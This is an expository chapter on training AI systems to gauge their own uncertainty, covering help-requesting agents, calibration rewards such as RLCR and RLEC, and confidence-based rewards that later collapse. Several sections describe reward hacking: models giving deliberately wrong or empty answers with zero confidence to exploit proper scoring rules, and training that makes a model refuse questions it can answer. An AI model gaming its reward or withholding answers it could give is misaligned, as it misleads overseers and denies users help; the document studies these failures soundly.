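CoinRun is one game with an unusual trap, so its results might not apply elsewhere. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) tested 23 methods for deciding whether a novice or an expert acts at each step, training and evaluating more than 2,600 policies across 19 environments. Their benchmark, YRC-Bench (for "yield and request control"), contains three grid puzzles from MiniGrid, eleven video games from Procgen and five simulated robot-arm tasks from CLIPort. In each environment, the novice has mastered the training tasks and the expert can do the harder or altered test tasks.

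YRC-Bench subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward for each step the expert takes. The penalty is a fraction α of the expert's average reward per step. If the expert averages 10 points in 100 steps, then at α = 0.5 the penalty is 0.05 points per request, or 1.5 points for 30 requests. At α = 1, an agent that leaves every step to the expert earns about nothing. The final score combines results over a range of α values, so a method cannot do well by always asking.

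The methods have no access to the expert or the test tasks before the test, which makes it hard to choose a threshold. Danesh and colleagues therefore simulated asking for help on the training tasks, using a deliberately undertrained agent as the novice and the real novice as the expert. They used this simulation to choose the thresholds for the uncertainty metrics and the asking probability for the random method.

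No method had the best score in more than three of the 19 environments. Asking at random with a well-chosen probability beat more sophisticated methods in several of them. Five methods applied a threshold to some measure of the novice's action distribution, such as its highest probability, its entropy or the gap in probability between the two most likely actions. As a group, these did significantly better than Deep SVDD in ten environments, whereas Deep SVDD did better in CoinRun with a moved coin. The benchmark's version of CoinRun leaves the coin in place and makes the test levels harder. In a harder level, a novice may well be unsure before it makes a mistake, so a threshold on its action probabilities has a better chance of working.

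To find out how much the methods could still improve, the researchers used PPO to train an oracle on the test tasks with the real expert, like the two extra policies in the CoinRun study. Threshold methods came close to the oracle in only three environments, which were the Procgen game Climber and two MiniGrid puzzles, one with a locked door and one with lava. In a CLIPort box-packing task, the best threshold method scored 0.73, compared with 0.83 for the weakest version of the oracle. The gaps in the other four CLIPort tasks were larger.

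Poorly chosen thresholds explain little of this. When Danesh and colleagues chose the thresholds using the real test conditions, scores barely changed except in CoinRun and another Procgen game, Bossfight. Replacing the threshold rules with policies from the oracle's training brought large gains in ten environments. A threshold on one number was therefore too simple a rule in about half the benchmark, however well the researchers set it.

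In 15 of the 19 environments, the oracle also did better when its inputs included raw observations than when it had only the novice's features or action probabilities. The advantage was largest in the Procgen games and the robot tasks, where the observations are images. Danesh and colleagues infer that an agent trained only to do a task by itself doesn't acquire information about its own uncertainty in a form another policy can easily use.

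## Rewarding a language model for accurate confidence: RLCR

The agents in CoinRun and YRC-Bench decided when to ask for help using numbers, such as action probabilities, that nobody had trained to indicate uncertainty. A language model can instead state its confidence as a number, and a training algorithm can reward it for getting that number right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) call their version reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. It made a model's stated confidence much more accurate on the kind of question it had trained on, with almost no loss in correct answers. The improvement was smaller on other kinds of question.

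### Why rewarding right answers teaches guessing

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the usual way to train a reasoning model, gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If the model's best answer has a probability p of being right, giving that answer earns p on average, while declining to answer earns 0. So even an answer with a 2% chance of being right earns a higher average reward than "I don't know".

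Training still discourages admissions of ignorance exactly as much as errors when each reward is compared with the group's average. In a group of eight responses with one lucky guess, five wrong answers and two admissions of ignorance, the guess scores +0.875 and the other seven score −0.125 each. The model's stated confidence doesn't affect its reward.

Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, made the same point about benchmarks when it launched AA-Omniscience, a test of difficult factual questions. It reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. A model with 600 right answers, 200 wrong answers and 200 refusals has a rate of 50%. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy.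 The firm's figures for October and November 2026 vary widely:

| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 4% |

The two Gemini figures, which also appear on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, show that a leading model need not guess often, but they don't show which training method made the difference. Benchmarks also still favour attempting an answer. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on these questions counts for 10% of its overall index and not hallucinating for 5%.

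### What ordinary training does to confidence

In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems with the usual reward. The entropy of its token probabilities soon collapsed. Before training, the model generally gave higher probabilities to the tokens in its right responses than to those in its wrong ones. Training raised both and narrowed the gap, so the model's confidence rose but became less informative about whether it was right. Rewarding entropy weakened these effects, and penalizing it strengthened them.

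Training could improve the model's answers without lowering its entropy much. When Jin and colleagues adjusted the bonus to keep entropy near its original level, the model ended with higher accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, than it did without the bonus.

*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) offers a partial explanation for the rise in confidence. A language model represents each piece of text as a list of numbers, or vector, and the vectors for different texts often point in similar directions. An update that makes a rewarded token more likely in one context therefore tends to make it more likely in others. Because the model itself sampled that token, the update strengthens a tendency the model already had.

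Damani and colleagues measured the confidence that a model states in words. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from some of the training questions, so the model often had to answer from incomplete information. Training with the ordinary reward raised the model's average calibration error on six other datasets from 0.40 to 0.46.

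On HotpotQA itself, calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.37, mostly because accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. Almost all of the model's stated confidences were above 90%, and a model that is right 63% of the time and always states 100% confidence has a calibration error of 0.37. The stated confidences were also no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.50). The harm varies between models, and the ordinary reward left the newer Qwen3-8B's calibration almost unchanged.

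### When abstaining pays

One remedy is to penalise wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs λ. Answering then earns on average

p − λ(1 − p) = (1 + λ)p − λ

which is positive when p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). For λ = 1 the threshold is 1/2, and for λ = 3 it is 3/4. A model with a 60% chance of being right gains 0.2 on average by answering when λ = 1 but loses 0.6 when λ = 3. This is Chow's rule from the previous section, with abstention in place of a helper.

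Such a reward teaches the model whether its confidence is above or below one threshold, but not how confident to be. Damani and colleagues trained a model with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, which also puts the threshold at 1/2. When they told the model to answer every question and state its confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.31, only slightly lower than the 0.37 from ordinary training.

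### The RLCR reward

In RLCR, the model reasons about the question, gives an answer, writes a short analysis of what might be wrong with it and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared gap is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the rewards are:

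| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |

The honest confidence, 0.6, has the highest average. The proof that this holds for any p takes two lines:

average reward = p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

= p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero when q = p and lowers the expected reward otherwise, so the model does best by reporting its true chance of being right. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. When q = p, the expected reward is p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. For example, if the model reports its confidence honestly, an answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.36, while one with a 30% chance has an expected reward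 of 0.09.

Like any single probability, q does not separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

### Accuracy and calibration in and out of the training domain

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions and, in a separate experiment, on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. The main competitor was a second model of the same size, trained as a classifier to predict whether the RLVR model's answers were right. These are the results of HotpotQA training, with averages over the six other datasets, which cover trivia, mathematics, science and common sense:

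| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Other datasets: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. It also did better than the classifier without needing a second large model.

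The mathematics results were less clear. RLCR matched the accuracy of ordinary training (72.7% against 72.9%) and cut the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. But the classifier had the same calibration error and was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. RLCR caught up with the classifier when the researchers first trained the model on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis written by a stronger model. But this version's accuracy on unrelated datasets was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR. It often found the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

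The uncertainty analysis makes responses longer. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model averaged 249 tokens and the model with ordinary training (RLVR) averaged 92. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, it used 113 tokens and its calibration error rose only to 0.09. Asking the RLVR model to write the same analysis reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. Most of the improvement in calibration therefore comes from the reward.

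### How a model can exploit a confidence reward

A model rewarded only for calibration can score perfectly by giving wrong answers with a confidence of 0. When Damani and colleagues continued training an ordinarily trained model with only the Brier term, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. Its accuracy and calibration error were both zero. Applying the calibration reward only to the analysis and the confidence, and not to the answer, prevented this collapse. Accuracy stayed at 62.0%, but the AUROC was only 0.53.

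Adding a reward for correctness solves the problem only if that reward is large enough. At a stated confidence of 0, the Brier penalty is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so deliberately answering wrong reduces the penalty by at most 1. The reward of 1 for a right answer exactly offsets that maximum reduction.

The logarithmic score is also a proper rule, but its penalty for a right answer grows without limit as the stated confidence q approaches 0, because it adds ln q to the reward for a right answer and ln(1 − q) to the reward for a wrong one. If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, reporting 30% confidence earns an expected reward of 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.7 ln 0.7, or about −0.31. The model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0, which earns 0.

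Damani and colleagues tested this in a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five outcomes and could either predict the next one or give an invalid answer with a confidence of 0. With the logarithmic score, it almost always chose the invalid answer. With the Brier score, it kept predicting and was right 34.4% of the time. On HotpotQA, however, the logarithmic version did not have this problem and reached 59.5% accuracy, slightly less than RLCR.

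Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, turn these considerations into a definition. A reward is non-hackable if it meets three conditions:

- Higher confidence earns more when the answer is right and less when it is wrong.
- For any chance of being right, the honest confidence has the highest average reward.
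- The average reward for honest confidence rises with the chance of being right.

The logarithmic reward fails the third condition, and so does RLCR's reward if the designer doubles the Brier penalty. With the penalty multiplied by k, a model that reports its true chance p of being right has an expected reward of (1 − k)p + kp², which increases over the whole range of p only if k is at most 1. For k = 2 and a 25% chance of being right, the expected reward is −0.125, so the model does better to give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns 0. The same is true for any chance below 50%, or below about 65% with the logarithmic reward.

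Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with each reward. The table shows accuracy on three difficulty levels of their modified HotpotQA, which also removes paragraphs at random:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR's reward | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Double Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

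With the double penalty, the model lost about 15% of its correct answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. This fits the theory, since failing on purpose increases the reward only when the chance of success is low. Some responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

The damage depended heavily on the data. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, both hackable rewards in the table reduced accuracy to nearly zero, while on an easier set the double penalty did almost no harm. The definition guarantees the right incentives, but not good accuracy after training. One reward that satisfies it still reduced accuracy on the easiest of the difficult problems to 33%, compared with 53% for the correctness reward.

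### How abstention can remove the learning signal

An ideal decision-maker would use the threshold λ/(1 + λ). But Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that a model trained step by step with the same reward can end up refusing almost everything, including questions it can answer.

Let a be the probability that the model answers a given question. The training signal on its tendency to answer is

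a(1 − a) × [(1 + λ)p − λ]

The bracketed term is the average gain from answering. The factor a(1 − a) is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. A model that rarely answers gets few rewards for answering, so it has almost nothing to learn from.

Suppose λ = 3, and the model has a 90% chance of being right on half of the training questions and a 20% chance on the rest. On average, answering gains 0.6 on an easy question and loses 2.2 on a hard one. Because the same parameters influence both decisions, the larger losses on hard questions can also make the model less likely to answer easy ones. Once a, the probability of answering, has fallen to 0.001 on every question, the training signal to resume answering the easy ones is only 0.0006.

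Training often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, which should pull the model back. Che and colleagues prove that this pull contains the same factor a(1 − a), so it disappears together with the reward signal. The collapse is also easy to mistake for progress, because the average reward rises from below zero toward zero as the model stops answering.

They tested the theory on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mix of easy trivia questions, which the model usually got right, and hard ones, which it usually got wrong. They also tracked 500 separate easy questions. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering these fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control experiment, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 1.000. This is strong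 evidence that losses on the hard questions had made the model stop answering the easy ones. In a single run, a 7B model stopped answering just as fast and partly recovered after about 6,000 steps.

The collapse happens only if answering every question loses reward on average, and Che and colleagues built their training mixtures to meet this condition. TruthRL, an earlier method with λ = 1, reduced wrong answers without runaway refusal. Che and colleagues suggest that its training data may not have met the condition.

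The proposed fix is to remove abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence, and the designer applies a threshold only when the model is in use. The method is close to RLCR but gives correctness more weight. Under RLCR, a model that has probability p of being correct and reports p as its confidence has an expected reward of p². This is almost flat near p = 0, so the model gains very little from slightly improving an answer that is almost certainly wrong. Doubling the reward for correctness makes the expected reward p + p², which rises steadily from p = 0.

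With this reward and the same questions, the share of questions the 1.5B model would answer rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. However, the researchers used a small trained classifier to read the confidence from the model's internal state, and did not test confidence that the model states in words.

### Letting the user set the confidence target

A doctor and a quiz player want different confidence thresholds. Ideally, a user could write a target t into the prompt, and the model would answer only if its chance of being right exceeded t. The matching penalty for a wrong answer is λ = t/(1 − t), which is 9 for a target of 90%.

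In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model this way with random targets, but it refused about equally often whatever target the prompt gave. They then had the model state a confidence q instead, and rewarded it for how well q would serve users across all possible targets.

Training with RLCR is equivalent to training for all targets t at once, with equal weight on each. To see this, suppose the rewards for target t are scaled to 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, which leaves the threshold at t. Stating a confidence of q then means answering for every target up to q and abstaining for the rest. Integrating the rewards over the targets from 0 to q gives q − q²/2 for a right answer and −q²/2 for a wrong one. Doubling these gives 1 − (1 − q)² and −q², which are RLCR's rewards.

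Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. The model's accuracy was 39.5%, compared with 36.1% after ordinary training, and its AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.90. GPT-5, a leading model in 2025, was right 68.0% of the time, but its stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.71. A small model can therefore recognise its own mistakes better than a much stronger one, at least on the kind of problem it was trained on.

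*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) explains why the random targets had failed. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose half of a group's answers are right and half are wrong. With a target of 50%, the rewards are 1 and −1, so the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. With a target of 90%, the rewards are 1 and −9, so the average is −4 and the standard deviation is 5. After the subtraction and division, right answers score +1 and wrong answers score −1 in both cases, so the model receives the same signal for both targets. Only groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions preserve the difference, and such groups are rare.

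The RLEC method leaves out the division. Large penalties would then dominate training, so RLEC multiplies all rewards by (1 − t)^b and gradually raises b from 0 to 1. At a target of 90%, the penalty for a wrong answer shrinks from 9 to 0.9 during training, but the threshold stays the same because every reward shrinks by the same factor.

On eight benchmarks, raising the target from 10% to 90% increased a 4B model's abstention rate from about 19% to 49% and its accuracy on the questions it answered from about 68% to 81%. The model thus responds to the target but does not reliably reach it. RLEC also did not collapse, although the model could abstain throughout training, possibly because a tenth of the training prompts had a target of 0, at which wrong answers carry no penalty.

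He and colleagues compared RLEC with RLCR by using each target t as a threshold on RLCR's stated confidence. They scored a right answer 1 − t, a wrong one −t and an abstention 0, then averaged over the targets. RLCR scored higher with a 4B model (0.235 against 0.214), and RLEC scored higher with a 30B model (0.261 against 0.236). RLEC allows finer control, because the RLCR model stated its confidence only in steps of 0.1. But users of RLCR can see how doubtful an answer is, whereas RLEC shows them only whether it met the target.

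### Confidence on unfamiliar tasks

Outside the training domain, the model's stated confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones only moderately well, and it is usually too high. RLCR's AUROC on other datasets was 0.68 after training on HotpotQA and 0.60 after training on mathematics, compared with about 0.5 for ordinary training. Its calibration errors were 0.21 and 0.25, respectively. Damani and colleagues also sampled several answers to the same question and added up the confidences of those that contradicted one another. At most one of these answers can be right, so the sum should not exceed 1. It was close to 1 on HotpotQA but often higher on unfamiliar datasets, which means that at least some of the confidences were too high.

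Factual questions are the hardest test for a model trained on mathematics. Wu and colleagues' model answered only 5.8% of questions correctly on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. Training reduced its calibration error there from 0.82 to 0.46 and raised its AUROC from 0.56 to 0.70. Wu and colleagues point out that this calibration error is similar to that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model. But confidence and accuracy still differed by an average of 46 percentage points, so a user could not rely on the model's stated confidence.

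RLEC had the same difficulty, although its training included HotpotQA as well as mathematics. He and colleagues measured how far accuracy on answered questions fell below each target, averaged over targets from 0 to 90%. On a verified version of SimpleQA, the 30B model's average shortfall was 36.8 percentage points. The model was right 8.3% of the time when it had to answer every question. A model with that accuracy that abstained at random would have an average shortfall of about 37.5 points. RLEC answered fewer of these questions when the target was high, but it was only slightly better than chance at choosing which ones to skip.

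## Rewarding a language model for being confident: self-certainty and majority vote

RLCR needs a known answer to every training question. Such answers are expensive to collect, and for the hardest problems nobody may have them. In 2025, several groups tried using the model's confidence itself as the reward, which requires no known answers. Unlike RLCR's reward for accurate confidence, these rewards rise with confidence even if the answer is wrong. The approach relies on language models' tendency to be more confident when they are right. The first results were surprisingly good, but longer training often produced models that were certain of wrong answers.

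### Three confidence rewards

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced Intuitor, which rewards self-certainty. For each token of a response, the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Self-certainty measures how far these probabilities are from being all equal:

self-certainty = −(1 / (n·V)) Σ Σ ln(V · p(j))

Here n is the number of tokens in the response, V is the size of the vocabulary and p(j) is the probability of vocabulary token j. The sums run over the n positions and the V vocabulary tokens.

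RENT, the method in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025), rewards low entropy instead:

reward = (1 / n) Σ Σ p(j) ln p(j)

The two formulas can disagree about which response is more confident. For a single token and a vocabulary of four, they give these values:

| Token probabilities | Self-certainty | Entropy reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | −1.39 |
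| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.08 | −0.17 |
| 0.5, 0.498, 0.001, 0.001 | 2.42 | −0.71 |

The entropy reward is highest when one token has almost all the probability. Self-certainty is highest in the last row, where two tokens are almost equally likely, because it depends mostly on how unlikely the other tokens are.

The third reward uses agreement among final answers instead of token probabilities. In *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the model answers the same question many times. Each response earns 1 if its final answer is the most common one and 0 otherwise. Suppose five of eight responses end in 12, two in 15 and one in 9. Subtracting the average reward of 0.625 gives the responses ending in 12 a score of +0.375 and the others −0.625. If the true answer is 15, training on these scores makes the right answer less likely. Unlike an ensemble of separate networks, the vote samples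 one network repeatedly, so an error that the network makes consistently produces no disagreement. The method also needs answers that a program can compare, which rules out essays and most open-ended questions.

### The gains reported in 2025

Zuo and colleagues trained each model on the questions of the benchmark they would test it on, without the answers. Prabhudesai and colleagues did the same, except on one benchmark with separate training questions. Zhao and colleagues trained on 7,500 mathematics problems and tested on other questions, including programming tasks. These are some of their results:

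| Method and model | Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTRL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 12.9% | 40.2% |
| TTRL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 (easier mathematics) | 46.7% | 83.4% |
| TTRL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.1% | 27.7% |
| TTRL, Llama 3.1 8B | AIME 2024 | 4.6% | 10.0% |
| Intuitor, Qwen2.5-3B | MATH-500 | 54.4% | 61.2% |
| Intuitor, Qwen2.5-3B | LiveCodeBench (programming) | 9.3% | 15.3% |
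| RENT, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | 11.0% | 27.0% |
| RENT, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 76.2% | 82.3% |

Training the 3B model on true answers gave 63.6% on MATH-500, slightly more than Intuitor, but only 8.5% on LiveCodeBench. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Intuitor carried over better to programming because it rewards the whole response, not just the final answer.

Some of the improvement has little to do with reasoning. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a smaller model in the Intuitor experiments, went from 0.2% to 71.1% on a set of school mathematics problems, but it had initially produced repetitive text. Prabhudesai and colleagues therefore included two controls, one that rewarded answers only for being in the correct format and one that gave random rewards. Averaged over five benchmarks, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 50.2% and both controls scored 52.8%. Intuitor reached 55.5%,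 TTRL 55.9% and RENT 57.7%. About a third of RENT's gain could therefore have come from better formatting or from side effects of training. Its lead over TTRL comes entirely from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems.

Another result from Zuo and colleagues is harder to explain away. After training, a single response was right more often than the original model's majority vote, even though the reward came only from such votes.

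### The sharpening theorem

In March 2026, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what the majority-vote reward does to a single question. Let p be the share of the model's responses that end in the majority answer. Training maximises the reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from the model as it was before the update. The ideal update turns p into

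p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

For p = 0.6 and β = 1, the formula gives a share of about 0.80. It does not contain the true answer, so the share rises to 0.80 whether the majority is right or wrong. Each ideal update multiplies the odds of the majority answer, p / (1 − p), by e^(1/β), which is about 2.7 here. Three more updates raise the share to 0.92, 0.97 and 0.99.

By the theorem, if this process continues, the share approaches 1 and the model ends up always giving the answer that was most common at the start. This assumes that the majority answer never changes during training and that every real update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the ideal one. The remaining share, 1 − p, then shrinks geometrically. With β = 1, ideal updates would eventually cut it by 63% each time. If each update covers only a tenth of the distance, the cut is about 6%, and a tenfold reduction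 takes about 35 updates.

He and colleagues checked the assumptions on four mathematics problems, training on one at a time with 1,024 responses per update. On each problem, the most common answer started with a share of 7% to 15%, never lost its lead, and reached at least 98.5% after 50 updates. With fewer responses, the first assumption is less likely to hold. If the model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, the second wins about 17% of votes among eight responses. According to *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026), the field still lacks a formal account of when such votes are reliable.

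The derivation also measures the penalty from the latest version of the model, so the limit on change moves with the model. If it used the original model instead, the share in the example would stop at 0.80.

Sharpening explains why accuracy rises at first. Suppose a model's single responses are right 50% of the time, while its majority votes are right on 70% of the questions. Complete sharpening makes every response match the original vote, so accuracy would rise to 70% and stay there. Sharpening each question separately cannot explain how TTRL surpassed the original vote, or why accuracy later falls below its starting point. Both effects require training on one question to change the answers to others.

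### Early gains and later collapse

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with the majority-vote reward and once with a reward based on the true answers. Early in training, the majority-vote model matched or beat the other model on three competition benchmarks. Its reward then kept rising while its benchmark scores fell.

The researchers also tracked reward accuracy, the share of responses for which the vote and the true answer give the same reward. A wrong vote can still produce many correct rewards. Suppose three of eight responses give the same wrong answer, one gives the right answer and the other four give four different wrong answers. The vote is wrong, but the last four responses correctly get 0, so reward accuracy is 50%. If all eight responses later agree on the wrong answer, reward accuracy falls to zero. In the experiment, reward accuracy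 fell as the reward rose. Agreement among responses was a useful sign of correctness until the model could earn rewards by agreeing with itself. Similarly, a policy trained in a learned world model exploits the model's errors.

Changing the settings delayed the decline but rarely prevented it. He et al. varied the sampling temperature, the batch size for updates, the number of responses per question and the penalty for moving away from the original model, for five confidence rewards. Using more responses per question makes the majority vote more reliable, but it also made the model collapse sooner. With 32 responses the model collapsed within 180 steps and with 16 within 220, while with eight it lasted a full pass through the data. A penalty with β = 0.005 delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. By the formula above, a penalty that weak lets the odds of the majority answer grow by a factor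 of e^200, so it could hardly have delayed collapse much longer. Even with the most stable combination of settings, the model collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data.

To see whether training corrects mistakes or only reinforces existing answers, the researchers trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a reward for giving its own tokens a high average log-probability. The model's most likely answer changed from wrong to right in two runs and from right to wrong in one. In the other 22, the model became more confident in its original answer.

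The way a model fails depends on the reward:

- With self-certainty and majority vote, accuracy declined gradually.
- With the probability of the whole response as the reward, answers became very short. This reward multiplies the token probabilities together. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a response of 10 tokens earns 0.35 and one of 100 tokens earns 0.00003.
- With the two rewards based on average entropy or average log-probability, the model began to repeat itself. If 50 tokens have an average entropy of 1, adding 50 predictable repetitions with almost no entropy halves the average without improving the answer.

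Self-certainty is not reliably more stable than majority vote, however. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested both on several combinations of model and subject. When Qwen2.5-1.5B trained on science questions, majority vote produced a sharp rise in reward followed by falling performance, and self-certainty made training collapse. Only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model specialised in mathematics, stayed stable with majority vote on mathematics problems, and even its training collapsed after about 200 steps with self-certainty.

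### Why a few questions are safer than many

Whether the model collapsed depended on the number of training problems. He and colleagues trained on subsets of 32 to 16,384 problems for 600 steps each. The model did not collapse with 128 problems or fewer, but always did with 512 or more. In another experiment, they trained on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, an American mathematics competition. Accuracy on those problems rose and then held steady, and accuracy on AIME 2024 also improved. Using the method on a small set of test questions, as in TTRL, is therefore much safer than using it on a large general collection.

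He and colleagues attribute this to local overfitting. A model can memorise its preferred answers to 32 problems without changing much else. After 600 steps, the model trained on 32 problems had moved about half as far from the original as the one trained on 512.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, October 2026) gives a more precise explanation. Some of a network's parameters affect mainly one problem, while others push all its answers the same way, for instance toward a particular number. With N problems, each problem-specific parameter receives only 1/N of the training signal, whereas a shared parameter receives the signal from all of them. Adding problems therefore slows sharpening on each problem but not the growth of a shared bias.

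In Ding's simplest model, every problem has two possible answers and the model votes with three responses. If p is the probability of one answer, the average push toward it is proportional to

p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

This is zero at p = 0.5 and positive above it, so each problem moves toward its current majority. Between p = 0.21 and p = 0.79, where a problem is still undecided, the push increases with p. A small accidental bias toward one answer therefore increases the push toward that answer on every undecided problem, which strengthens the bias. Outside this range, the push weakens as p approaches 0 or 1, and the bias fades. The outcome depends on whether the problems leave the undecided range before the shared bias is large enough to change their answers.

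In simulations where the preferred answers started at p = 0.62, collapse became likely above about 540 problems. The closeness to 512 means little, because Ding chose the strength of the shared parameter, and doubling it cut the threshold to less than a quarter of its original value. Models whose answers all started outside the undecided range never collapsed.

Ding then trained a small Transformer (the type of network behind language models) to decide whether the first three of six digits have a larger sum than the last three. With more training problems, a standard version more often collapsed into giving the same answer to every input. A second version processed each input twice, with the two halves swapped the second time, and subtracted one output from the other. The subtraction cancels any bias common to both outputs, and this version never collapsed. When Ding added a shared bias back,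 the collapses returned. These results are strong evidence for the mechanism, although the network and task are tiny compared with a language model's. Forecasts made before training matched the more common outcome in 71% of cases, and nearly all the errors came from predicting too few collapses.

An obvious remedy, a bonus for varying the answers across problems, stopped the Transformer from giving every problem the same answer, but accuracy still fell to chance. The network's answers instead followed another shared pattern that was balanced between the two options and unrelated to the task.

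### Learning from wrong votes

Because problems share the model's parameters, training on wrong answers to some can also improve answers to others. He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was wrong and made up more than 40% of its answers. After about 100 steps of training, every vote was wrong, but scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 had still improved. In a smaller test, training separately on each of six problems whose top-rewarded answers were mostly wrong changed the model's answers to two unseen problems from wrong to right. Those two were easy cases, since the model's most confident answers to them were already usually right.

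Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain how wrong rewards can improve a model. An update combines the signals from a whole batch of questions, and a question's own signal accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's response to it. Among 76 questions with wrong majority answers in the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, the combined majority-vote update still made the right answer more likely for 82%.

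This works because the errors point in different directions and largely cancel, while the signals from correct votes add up. Wilson and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between the majority-vote update and the update from true answers. The cosine is 1 when the updates point in the same direction, 0 when their directions are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. After correcting for sampling noise, it was 1 within the margin of error on all five models they tested.

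They then corrupted the true rewards in two ways. Flipping 30% of them at random left the direction of the update unchanged. Flipping about as many by one rule for every question, which targeted the longest right responses and the shortest wrong ones, lowered the cosine to −0.13. An error that many questions share is therefore far more harmful than an equally frequent error that varies from question to question. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reach a similar conclusion from 58 studies of faulty rewards. In one of these, a checker that wrongly accepted responses containing the word "python" reduced a model's accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%.

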